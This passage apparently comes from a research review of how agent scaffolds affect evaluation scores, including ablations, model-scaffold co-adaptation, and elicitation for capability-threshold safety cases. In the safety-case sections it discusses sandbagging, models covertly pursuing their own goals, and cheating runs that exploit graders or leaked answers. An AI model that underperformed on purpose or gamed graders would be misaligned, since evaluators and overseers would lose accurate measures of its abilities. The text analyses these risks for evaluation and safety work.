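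Zhang and Liu say they kept the rest of the scaffold fixed when they removed a component. But they also report a 34-iteration search and a progress curve for every variant, so each variant evidently went through its own search.

| Variant | Score | Loss | Tokens used in the search (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.0 | – | 743 |
| No links from values to evidence | 70.7 | 10.3 | 722 |
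| No tools for reading tables and figures | 66.1 | 14.9 | 555 |
| No division into stages | 60.5 | 20.5 | 700 |

The underlying agent scored 57.4 without Beaver's scaffold, so the scaffold added 23.6 points. The losses from the three ablations sum to 45.7 points, almost twice as much, which suggests that the components depend heavily on one another. The search could have found a replacement for each missing part but failed to, so these results are stronger evidence that Beaver needs the parts than a frozen ablation would have been.

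The links to evidence are unusual because they aren't scored. Zhang and Liu think they mainly help the search diagnose mistakes. If so, removing the links from the finished system might lower the score very little, and removing them and then re-tuning would lower it more. But they also describe a paper on which the variant without links mixed up groups of patients, so the links may help the agent directly as well. A frozen removal would distinguish between these explanations.

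The division into stages also helps both the agent and the search, which relies on the stages to decide what to fix. The 20.5 points credited to the division therefore combine both benefits.

The exact losses are uncertain for other reasons. The eight papers used in the search are among the 23 test papers, so a more effective search could also have fitted those eight more closely. The variant without table and figure tools used a quarter fewer tokens than the full system over the same number of iterations. The reported standard deviations, from 0.7 to 2.1 points, seem to come from running each finished scaffold three times. They don't measure how much the result would change if the search ran again and found different patches.

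Re-tuning also takes a lot of compute. The searches for the three reduced variants used about 2 billion tokens, 2.7 times as many as the search for the full system. Starting with frozen removals and re-tuning only where the loss is large uses fewer tokens. The full system should then get the same amount of extra tuning, because otherwise the reduced system's extra tuning would hide some of the component's value.

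### When the model has adapted to the scaffold

Developers also train models on runs inside a particular scaffold, which adapts the models' weights to it. Switching a component on or off can then put a model in a situation its training didn't cover.

In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to make deliveries in a simulated city, using two methods that both rewarded it for its earnings. In the first, the model worked from the ordinary record of its observations, while in the second it stopped every eight actions to summarise what had happened and used the summary in its next decisions. The researchers then gave each version a ReAct loop and tried several memory modules that neither had used in training. The table shows how much each module changed hourly profit compared with a simple memory.

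| Memory module | No training | Trained on the ordinary record | Trained with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicCheatsheet | −2.89 | −0.60 | +2.44 |
| MemoryBank | +2.90 | −1.59 | +1.24 |
| OpenClaw | +3.36 | −0.83 | +0.74 |

MemoryBank helped the untrained model and the one trained with summaries, but hurt the one trained on the ordinary record. The credit for training also depends on which memory is used. Training on the ordinary record raised profit by 5.62 with the simple memory but by only 1.13 with MemoryBank.

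The researchers conclude that developers should train a model together with the scaffold it will use. The memory results fit this conclusion, but unfamiliar components don't always hurt performance. Adding a debate between agents raised the profit of the model trained on the ordinary record from 5.80 to 7.87. The results table has no error bars, so differences of about one unit may be noise.

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) found a similar limit with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained for the SWE-agent scaffold. The task was to write a method missing from a file. Inside a scaffold with a ten-step limit, the trained model beat the original model. Without a scaffold, both models did better, and the trained model had no advantage. Inside the scaffold, the trained model matched its performance without one only when the limit was raised to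 75 steps. An evaluator who tested only inside the scaffold would have mistaken skill at using it for a general gain in coding ability.

This can also bias comparisons between scaffolds. According to *DCAS* (2026), four open collections of training runs for coding agents (SWE-Gym, Nebius, SWE-Lego and CoderForge) all come from OpenHands. A model trained on them learns the tools and message formats of OpenHands, which may give OpenHands an advantage over scaffolds that were not in the model's training data.

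### Dividing credit between model and scaffold

In *HarnessForge*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026) adapted the scaffold and then the model in each of three rounds. GPT-5.5 edited the scaffold of a small Qwen3 model, and the researchers then trained the model on its successful runs in the new scaffold. They also tried adapting only the scaffold and only the model. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-4B on ToolHop, a benchmark of questions that require several tool calls in sequence.

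| | Original scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 41.03 | 50.26 |
| **Trained model** | 46.67 | 52.82 |

Together, the two kinds of adaptation added 11.79 points, of which the Shapley value assigns 7.69 to the scaffold and 4.10 to the training. Adapting the scaffold alone added 9.23 points and training alone added 5.64. These sum to more than the total, so the two gains overlap somewhat. Adapting either the scaffold or the model can make up for part of what the other lacks.

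Pairing models and scaffolds that had adapted to different versions of each other gave the opposite impression, that improvements to either one add little without the other. On API-Bank, another benchmark of tool use, the final model in the final scaffold succeeded 77.19% of the time, compared with 69.30% for the original pair. The final scaffold averaged only 71.93% with earlier versions of the model, and the final model averaged 71.06% in earlier scaffolds, so most of the gain disappeared when either was replaced.

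The re-tuned tests showed overlap and the frozen tests showed dependence, as one would expect from the same system, but the comparison isn't clean because the tests used different benchmarks. The API-Bank scores are also multiples of 1/114, which suggests a test of 114 tasks. If so, the matched pair leads the mismatched ones by only six or seven tasks.

The model and the scaffold share the credit for such a system's performance. The mismatched scores are relevant for someone who plans to swap in another model, and the re-tuned scores for someone who can retrain the model.

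### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

Scaffolds also change during ordinary development. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding scaffold, with one fixed model, Qwen3-Next-80B. They hosted the model themselves so that no provider could change it. They ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

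The releases scored 30.5% on average, ranging from 23% to 39%, with no significant upward trend (*p* = 0.231). Some of the earliest releases scored highest. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones. The newer releases began with longer prompts and took 18% more turns, and each turn resent the growing history to the model.

The rise in token use is much better established than the differences in score. The close agreement between the two attempts doesn't rule out chance as the cause of the changes in score, although Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that it does. The attempts disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for each release. With an error that large, the scores of 35 equally good releases would span about 10 points by chance. The actual range of 16 points suggests that some releases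 differ, but a ranking of individual releases would be unreliable.

A steady improvement of a few points could also have gone unnoticed. The ten-minute limit on each run may have cut off more runs of the later, slower releases. Later releases may also have suited newer models better than the one tested. Holding the model fixed isolates the scaffold's effect on that model, so the flat scores don't show that the development work was useless to people who had upgraded both the scaffold and the model.

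Qwen Code 0.1.5 came out a day after version 0.1.4 and had the same score, 26%, but used 52% more tokens. The release included rewritten search tools and a change in how the scaffold presents tool output to the model. Qwen Code averaged ten releases a week, and most such scaffolds update themselves or urge the user to update. Unless experimenters fix the version, they may be comparing different scaffolds when they run the full agent one week and the reduced agent the next.

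### Whether stronger models need scaffolds less

Scaffolds may matter less as models get stronger, because stronger models can do more of the scaffold's work themselves. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compared how successive Claude Opus models behaved in the same generic scaffold. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, the rate of reading only a chosen range of lines from a file rose from 6.9% to 57.7%, and the use of a setting that shortens test output rose from 22.7% to 99.8%. A component that trims files and test results to save context would probably have helped the older model more.

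Models of similar strength can also need different components. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.7 used the scaffold's own editing command at a rate of 37.0%. GPT-5.5 used it at a rate of only 0.5% and mostly changed files with short Python programs, so removing the command would hardly affect it. An editing tool can matter much more to another model. The newsletter writer msukhareva recounts a developer's report that a small Qwen model scored about 28% on SWE-bench Pro with only a command line and 50.7% with an editing tool added. The size of this gain is uncertain because the account is second-hand and describes one person's test.

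*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), which had strong models build scaffolds for weaker ones, found that scaffolds help most when the weaker model makes many correctable errors. As the model improves, fewer errors remain, and a scaffold is more likely to disturb work that was already right. But a smaller gain in points doesn't always mean the scaffold has become less effective. Raising a score from 60% to 70% removes a quarter of the failures, and so does raising it from 90% to 92.5%.

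*Harness²* supports the idea that weaker models gain more on two of its three benchmarks. One round of scaffold rewriting in OpenCode raised the weaker GLM-5 by 11.5 points on WorkBuddy-Bench and Gemini 3.5 Flash by 5.1. These gains closed 32% of GLM-5's distance from a perfect score and 18% of Gemini's, so headroom alone doesn't explain the difference. A benchmark of legal work showed the same pattern. On JobBench, a set of professional tasks, the stronger Gemini gained slightly more, 4.5 points against 3.6. Even Claude Opus 5 gained between 3.0 and 5.5 points on the three benchmarks when it rewrote its own scaffold.

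Xu and colleagues also moved scaffolds written for Gemini 3.5 Flash to other models without changing them. On the coding tasks, GLM-5 gained 17.3 points, close to the 18.7 it gained from one round of rewriting done for it, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained 2.6. The scaffolds contained more than general methods, which weakens this as evidence that scaffolds transfer between models and help weaker ones more. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the scaffolds under instructions to include verified facts about the task's files, such as which entries in two files match. GLM-5 therefore received a stronger model's notes on the task it was about to attempt.

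Notes like these can't help with a different task. Using the lessons and scaffolds saved from JobBench to guide rewriting on WorkBuddy-Bench raised scores by 0.6, 0.5 and 2.9 points in that benchmark's three areas.

In other experiments, stronger models gained more. In the delivery simulation, MemoryBank raised a ReAct agent's hourly profit by 22.13 with GPT-5 mini, from 8.54 to 30.67, but by only 2.90 with the untrained Qwen3-4B. A model has to be good enough to use its memories. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that stronger models will increasingly work out their own procedures. Yet a single change to the paper's scaffold raised scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark by 1.37 to 7.29 points in all four configurations of model and reasoning effort.

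The GAIA study's headline gap on the harder questions depends on the flawed comparison with ReAct, which weakens what seems to be the clearest evidence against the idea that scaffolds matter less for stronger models. That gap was for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model tested. The gap between Starace's two planning scaffolds, with faulty runs counted as failures, was 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 2 for Sonnet 4.6 and 4 for Opus 4.7, so the weakest Claude model was by far the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold. The pattern is less regular across developers, since the gap was 11 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4 for GPT-5.5.

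Haiku's results also show why a model can't have one general level of sensitivity to scaffolds. Its score on GAIA depended heavily on which planning scaffold it used, but in Liu's experiment it scored about the same with all five components as with tools alone.

The evidence indicates that a component loses its value when the model starts doing the same job unaided, and can gain value when the model becomes able to use it. Both sides of the dispute make broader claims than this. Whether the value rises or falls depends on the component and the task, so a developer has to repeat the ablation when the model changes.

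### Recording the conditions of a credit

A component's credit should be reported with the model version, scaffold version, task set and date, and with whether the ablation was frozen or re-tuned. For example, removing skills from a finished scaffold, without re-tuning it, lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on WorkBuddy-Bench by 5.3 points in October 2026. Shortening this to "skills add 5.3 points" leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret the result.

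The date shows readers that the credit may no longer hold. Anthropic's figures for the "think" tool, for example, predate its advice to use extended thinking instead in most cases. A developer who still uses such a component can easily check whether it helps by removing it from the current agent and rerunning the same tasks. If the score doesn't fall by more than chance would explain, the old result no longer justifies keeping the component.

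## What capability-threshold claims require of component evidence

A claim that a model is below a capability threshold concerns the best the model could do. Component effects measured around one agent are weak evidence of that, because a component that doesn't raise the score there might raise it in a scaffold the evaluator never tried. A developer can reasonably delete such a component from a product, but deleting it is risky in an evaluation meant to show what a model can't do.

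### From risk model to elicitation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. One kind, the inability argument, relies on the model being unable to do the harmful thing even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out such an argument for cyberattacks. It runs from a broad claim of safety down to a test score, and every step has to hold:

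1. The risk model names an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. For example, a technical non-expert might use the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Developers start with the easiest attacks, since a model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.
2. Proxy tasks stand in for the attack. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a practice system. The developer has to show that failing these tasks implies failing at the real attack, and which score corresponds to an apprentice's skill.
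3. The model attempts the tasks, on its own or with a person's help, and has to score below that level.
4. The developer argues that elicitation was adequate. The low score must not come from weak effort by the evaluators, or from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model.

Scaffolds matter most for the claim about elicitation. Goemans and colleagues say the effort required depends on the attacker in the risk model. Limited effort may be enough if the attacker is unsophisticated, but for a sophisticated attacker, evaluators should add tools, agent scaffolds and fine-tuning, and keep revising them until accidental failures disappear and further work brings little improvement. Evaluators should also watch public leaderboards for new techniques, although some people will keep better ones secret. Their template simply assumes that weak effort and sandbagging are the only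 important sources of underelicitation.

*Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* was written partly by staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It says the template gives a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but that confidence in the argument should decrease as scores approach the threshold. Evaluators are never certain that the proxy tasks represent real attacks, that the threshold is in the right place or that the model isn't deliberately underperforming. With a threshold of 50%, these doubts matter little for a model that scores 5% but a great deal for one that scores 45%.

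*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much confidence such an argument needs, using a fragment of the cyber template with seven parts that must all be true. If the parts are independent, a developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the whole fragment (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the whole falls to 48%. If adequate elicitation is one of the required parts and the developer is 90% sure of it, confidence in the conclusion can't exceed 90%, however good the rest of the evidence is.

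### The highest score within reach

Let *A* be the set of all configurations that the relevant attacker or user could reach, with any scaffold, prompt, budget, number of attempts and fine-tuning available to them. Let *f*(*a*) be the model's score on the proxy tasks in configuration *a*, and let τ be the threshold. The inability claim is then

max *f*(*a*) < τ, over all *a* in *A*.

An evaluator can test only a subset *T* of these configurations. Apart from noise, the best score in *T* can't be higher than the best score in *A*. So if the best tested score is above τ, the model has crossed the threshold, but a best score below τ doesn't show that it hasn't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) likewise argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds.

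Ablations add configurations to *T*, but the new ones are all close to the full agent. In Liu's experiment with five components, an evaluator who tested the full agent and then removed each component separately would have found a best score of 0.254, from the agent without memory. The agent with only tools scored 0.284, but these ablations would have missed it because it lacks four of the full agent's components. If the threshold had been 0.27, the evaluator would have wrongly placed the model below it, although Liu's scores are noisy enough that the difference between these two agents may be due to chance. Testing all 32 combinations would have found the better agent, but those cover only five components, in one wording, with at most four steps per question.

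*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how far a reasonable scaffold can fall below the maximum. The paper's own agent had a Bash shell, a Python shell and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages per run. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best known public scaffold for that model reached 62.2%. The best scaffolds typically used more computation, offered the model more tools or options, and had prompts written for the benchmark. This comparison can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap of about 29 points, but a threshold claim doesn't require that breakdown.

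Part of the 29-point gap may come from differences between the June and October 2024 versions of the model. But even the best of the six scaffolds that Guo and colleagues listed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 53.6%, so treating that score as the model's limit would have underestimated it by 8.6 points.

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. They expected agents to score 54% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026 with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best scaffolds. They expected scores to reach 90% around March 2026 with strong elicitation and in January 2028 with weak elicitation. A developer who planned safeguards around the weak-elicitation forecast would have expected almost two more years to prepare.

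The weak-elicitation forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 76.8% with extended thinking in the minimal mini-SWE-agent. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for the growing use of computation for reasoning.

A developer also has to state what belongs in *A*. Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises the safety case for not specifying whether "the model" included scaffolds, long-term memory and tools. Without that information, readers can't tell which configurations the claim covers. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration.

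Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, were more explicit about the attacker they assumed. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, they tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, the ability to collect training data for harmful tasks, and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing time, but not the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Stating these assumptions lets readers see what the result covers, even if they disagree with them.

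*A* also grows as people publish better techniques, so an inability claim needs an end date or a plan for retesting. If the risk is that the model will act against its developer's intentions, human skill doesn't limit *A*. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a model might use abilities that no evaluator had managed to elicit.

### Which mistake costs more

A methods paper that credits a useless component misleads readers who copy it. In a safety case, the same mistake wastes some computation, but the agent still reached the score. Discarding a component that helps only in combination with others, such as the lesson writer or lesson reader, is more serious because the evaluator then reports too low a maximum score for the agent.

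Methods papers and safety evaluations should therefore treat uncertain results differently. For example, Qian and colleagues' results don't settle whether the controller in Qwen3.8 Flash's scaffold added nothing or 10 points to the model's score. A methods paper shouldn't claim on that evidence that the controller helps Qwen, but a safety evaluator should keep the controller in the scaffold.

Picking the best of many configurations inflates the score. This is a flaw in a methods paper, but it makes a claim that a model lacks a capability more cautious. However, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that an overly strict evaluation can lead to needless restrictions, and that people may then distrust it when a real danger appears.

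For a capability-threshold claim, an evaluator should count any valid success in a realistic scaffold, even if the gain came from a better prompt or a larger budget. A success is valid if the model did the task under the conditions in the risk model, without finding a leaked answer or exploiting a fault in the grader. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that it would complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. If METR had counted cheating runs as successes, the estimate would have been 3 hours 50 minutes. Ablations and placebo controls can help identify invalid successes by exposing leaked answers.

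Lucky successes also count if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5% of independent attempts. An evaluator who makes 20 attempts has a 36% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 100 has a 99.4% chance of at least one. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking challenges. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for vulnerabilities, but would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. Whether 367 attempts belong in *A* therefore depends on the risk model.

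An attacker who can recognise success can try several scaffolds on the same task. If one scaffold solves tasks 1 to 30 of 100 and another solves tasks 21 to 50, each scores 30%, but together they solve 50%. METR made a similar calculation using the best result from any agent on each task, and got a time horizon of about 10 hours. METR considers this figure much too high for a single attempt, because it is based on the luckiest agent for each task, picked after the fact, and may include cheating. A fair estimate would use scaffolds chosen in advance and the number of attempts specified in the risk model.

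### "The gain came from the scaffold, so the model has not crossed"

Suppose the threshold is solving 50% of the proxy tasks, and a model solves 20% on its own and 60% in a new scaffold. The developer runs an ablation, finds that the scaffold accounts for 40 points, and concludes that the model is still below the threshold.

The measurements may be sound, but a 40-point drop when the scaffold is removed doesn't show that the model is below a capability threshold. Removing the model might lower the score by all 60 points, so the drops can't be read as each component's share of the score. Concluding that the model is below the threshold also assumes that the threshold applies to the model alone, but an attacker can use a scaffold.

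Barnett and Thiergart note that GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, in the original tests for the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Crediting the scaffold with those gains would not reduce the risk from an attacker who used it with the model.

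Attribution matters only for capability thresholds like those in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025), which are defined by how much access to a model would add to an attacker's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. If a scaffold works just as well with an older public model, or with no model, access to the new model adds little. Evaluators can test this by keeping the scaffold and replacing the model.

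In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) planted nine vulnerabilities in a small program and searched for them with a 1.2-billion-parameter model in an elaborate scaffold. The scaffold matched suspicious patterns in the code, fed the program inputs prepared by hand, and detected memory errors as the program ran. The full system found all nine vulnerabilities. Without the handmade parts, the model identified two of the vulnerable lines but couldn't trigger any of the bugs.

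Riegler and colleagues conclude that the scaffold deserves credit for the system's success. The drop from nine bugs found to zero without the scaffold doesn't establish this, because it would also occur if the model and the scaffold each needed the other. Their breakdown by component is better evidence, since it attributes seven of the nine finds to the prepared inputs and pattern matching. Running the system without the model would settle the question, but only for this program, because the researchers had repeatedly revised the scaffold against the same nine bugs.

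Riegler and colleagues also discuss the objection that few attackers could build such a scaffold, which took months of work and specialist knowledge. They reply that state-backed groups and organised criminals don't face that barrier. The objection is a good reason to leave the scaffold out of *A* when the attacker is a novice, but only until someone publishes the scaffold.

### "Without this tool the score falls, so restricting the tool is a safeguard"

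Suppose removing the web browser lowers the score from 60% to 40%, again with a threshold of 50%. The developer blocks browsing and declares the model safe. The ablation measured one configuration without a browser, but the safeguard works only if every configuration without a browser stays below the threshold:

max *f*(*a*) < τ, over all *a* in *A* without the tool.

An attacker without a given component can re-tune the rest of the scaffold, as the developer did after removing the planner in the earlier example. The model may also do the component's job another way, as GPT-5.5 did when it edited files with Python programs instead of the scaffold's editing command. Someone without a live browser could download the relevant documents beforehand.

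The developer must also be able to enforce the restriction. In many agents, the scaffold that carries out tool calls runs on the user's computer, so removing the browser from the developer's product doesn't stop a customer from connecting another one. With open weights, the developer has no control over which tools people connect. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the improvement in their biology tests came from browsing and from training the model not to refuse, but OpenAI can't stop people from giving gpt-oss a browser.

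*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) would classify the claim about the browser as a control argument, which holds that a system can't cause a catastrophe given certain restrictions. It requires that outsiders can't steal the weights and that attackers can't get around the restrictions. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, has to test the second claim. The developer could ask the team to reach the threshold without the browser, using any other tools, prompts and budget available to an attacker. If the team fell far short after a serious effort, that result would support the restriction much better than a frozen ablation can.

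### "Components have added at most *x* points, so a margin of *x* is enough"

Suppose a model scores 44% against a threshold of 50%, and no component in the developer's tests has added more than 5 points. The developer concludes that no new component will close the 6-point gap. This argument at least takes into account that better scaffolds may appear.

But an attacker can add more than one component. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the full NanoHarness agent gained 6.21 points, while its best single component gained 4.46. A margin equal to the largest single effect would therefore have been too small even for the components already tested. If components don't interact, *k* components that each add *x* points add *kx* in total, and components that reinforce each other can add more.

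The argument also assumes that untried components resemble the ones already tested. Wallace and colleagues reported that none of their additional methods for hacking tasks, which included training on another model's successful runs and having the model choose the best of several candidate actions at each step, added more than four points. That figure evidently doesn't cover very large numbers of attempts, given their own estimate for 367 attempts. They also acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that scaffolds that delegate work to subagents had improved performance in other studies. Their result is therefore much weaker evidence about more elaborate scaffolds than about the methods they tried, for which it is good evidence.

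Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a stronger OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk. The modified models scored below o3 overall, and OpenAI used this comparison rather than treating the four points as a safety margin. The comparison avoids guessing how much a future component might add, but the earlier judgement about o3 also depends on how well OpenAI had elicited o3's abilities.

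Past gains may be small because few people have tried to increase them. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast a gap of 33 points between weak and strong elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, but only 11 points on the hacking benchmark Cybench. They suggest that the Cybench gap was smaller because far less effort had gone into improving agents for it. A developer who based a safety margin on the Cybench figure would be treating that lack of effort as evidence of a limit on how much elicitation can raise scores.

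Percentage points are also a poor unit for a margin, since the same number of points can represent very different increases in ability. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research showing that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Some developers express their margins in effective training compute. If a developer tests again only after a fourfold increase, a better scaffold could use up the whole margin without any further training.

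### Setting a margin and an elicitation budget

Clymer and colleagues expect red teams to miss the best scaffold for a task, so they ask developers to show a safety margin large enough that progress in scaffolding is unlikely to make the system dangerous. Developers can instead monitor that progress and withdraw the model if necessary, but withdrawal works only if nobody else has the weights.

They suggest measuring the margin with easier versions of the dangerous task and with its component steps. If a model can do only a much easier version, the difference in difficulty is the margin. A score of zero on the hardest version doesn't show the margin, because a model can fail narrowly or by a long way. In the practice networks that Wallace and colleagues used to simulate longer attacks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Varying the number of hints could show how much help each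 model needed.

Barnett and Thiergart are sceptical of margins that rely on warning signs. Developers hope to see weaker "precursor" abilities well before dangerous ones, but the two may appear close together or at the same time. A better elicitation method could also raise both at once. This objection is most serious when a developer tests rarely and has little evidence of how performance changes with task difficulty.

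METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used a threshold argument with an explicit margin to address the risks that such models could greatly accelerate AI research or sustain themselves without human help. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected the trend forward to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for these dangers. Twenty hours is more than seven times the measured horizon but only about 1.5 times the projected worst case.

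METR also tried other scaffolds. OpenAI's own Codex scaffold gave a horizon of less than an hour, although on a somewhat different set of tasks. An evaluator who had used only Codex would have underestimated the model by a factor of almost three. METR thought a better scaffold might exist but was unlikely to change its conclusions. It based this partly on OpenAI's unverified assurance that the company had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically.

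There is no agreed standard for how hard evaluators should look for a better scaffold. Google DeepMind aims for the performance that a motivated bad actor could probably reach with a comparable amount of work. Its researchers note that further improvement is always possible, so the search has no natural stopping point. They think putting in more effort than an attacker would is probably too conservative, and they call the right amount an open question. Barnett and Thiergart disagree because they think an evaluation can rule out misuse only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities.

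A calculation supports Barnett and Thiergart, at least when the margin is small. If an evaluator and one attacker are equally skilled and search independently, each has an even chance of finding the better configuration. With nine such attackers, the evaluator has only a one in ten chance of finding the best one. Matching a typical attacker's effort is therefore adequate only if the margin covers the gap between the evaluator's best agent and the best one any attacker finds.

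Evaluators may also be able to fine-tune the model for the dangerous task or use a version without safety training, which outside users can't do. But someone who stole the weights could do the same.

A developer whose model is close to a threshold will find it hard to defend an inability argument and may have to rely on safeguards. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) revised Google DeepMind's safety case by adding claims about control mechanisms. Many of the objections it lists would defeat an inability argument on its own but are less serious for the revised case, and it argues that there are strong grounds for dropping the inability argument altogether.

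## How evaluators and reporting rules treat scaffolds

Evaluation rules mostly concern whether the evaluator looked hard enough for a good scaffold and whether the write-up describes the scaffold. Few address which component produced the score.

### METR's elicitation guidelines

In 2024 METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without making the evaluator do all of that work first. METR gave three reasons for not testing a model only as supplied. People may modify a model whose weights have leaked or are public. Users of a widely deployed model will try many prompts and tools. And a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test, which is harder to conceal if the evaluator tries to improve the score.

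The evaluator improves the agent on a development set of tasks and then scores it on a separate test set. The first step, basic elicitation, is to train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and to give it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the agent must be able to reason in writing, use a command line and handle tasks that don't fit in its context. An evaluator with several scaffolds has to run them all and keep the best, or justify running only some.

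The evaluator then sorts the remaining failures by how easily more elicitation could fix them.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Let the failure stand |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and let later cases stand |

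Work on the development set ends once the spurious failures are gone and the evaluator has dealt with either every other major type of failure or the five most important causes of failure.

To judge whether a failure that comes from a model's habits, such as giving up early, is easy to fix, METR suggests asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and whether it keeps recurring in the same direction. METR also counts failures as "real" if they are caused by unsophisticated scaffolding and a better design would take a lot of work to find, so a "real" failure isn't necessarily a limit of the model. For example, an agent might be unable to compress its progress on a long task into its context, and a new memory component might fix that.

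Counting spurious failures as successes makes sense for estimating a capability, but it would invalidate an ablation. One of the guidelines' examples of a spurious failure is an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left. Suppose a developer wants to know how much a reminder to check answers adds to the score. If the evaluator counts unchecked failures as successes in the arm without the reminder, the reminder will seem to add nothing, so the developer needs the uncorrected scores from both arms.

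At the end, evaluators record why the agent failed in each imperfect test run. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. An outside reviewer can check the recorded reasons against the transcripts, and another team can later test the declaration by trying to beat the score.

METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as it expected. According to METR's *Resources*, the page that introduced the guidelines, the score will be too low if a fixable limitation never shows up as a specific failure, and too high if the evaluator wrongly treats a failure as spurious.

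The same collection included a study of how much post-training enhancements, such as better scaffolds and fine-tuning, improve agents. It was meant to help evaluators roughly estimate how a model would perform after more elicitation. METR measured its own improvements on new tasks, to avoid testing a scaffold on the tasks used to develop it. It warned that the new tasks may have been too closely matched to the level of the best GPT-4 agents, which would exaggerate the effect. It also thought that others could probably improve agents significantly more, especially with access to the weights. Because the measured effect could be too high or too low, it is a poor basis for a safety margin.

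METR still uses parts of the method. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff still start by using a small development set to choose a scaffold for the model and fix spurious failures. They then run the agent six times on each task of a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in total, and afterwards check for cheating and for runs that were short of tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

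### Claude Code and Codex against general scaffolds

METR makes most of its measurements with two general scaffolds. ReAct is the familiar loop of action and observation. Triframe is more elaborate: before each action, an advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, and several raters compare the proposals. The agent executes only the proposal with the highest rating. (Starace modelled the planner, actor and rater in the GAIA study on Triframe, but Starace renamed that scaffold because the two designs differ substantially, so the GAIA results aren't evidence about Triframe itself.)

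Sceptics have asked whether the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models would do much better. In February 2026 METR tested this by comparing the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap.

| Model | Developer's scaffold | METR's scaffold | Bootstrap samples in which the developer's scaffold led |
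|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | ReAct | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Codex | Triframe | 14.5% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. METR concluded that the choice of scaffold doesn't make a huge difference for these two models, and probably doesn't for other recent ones.

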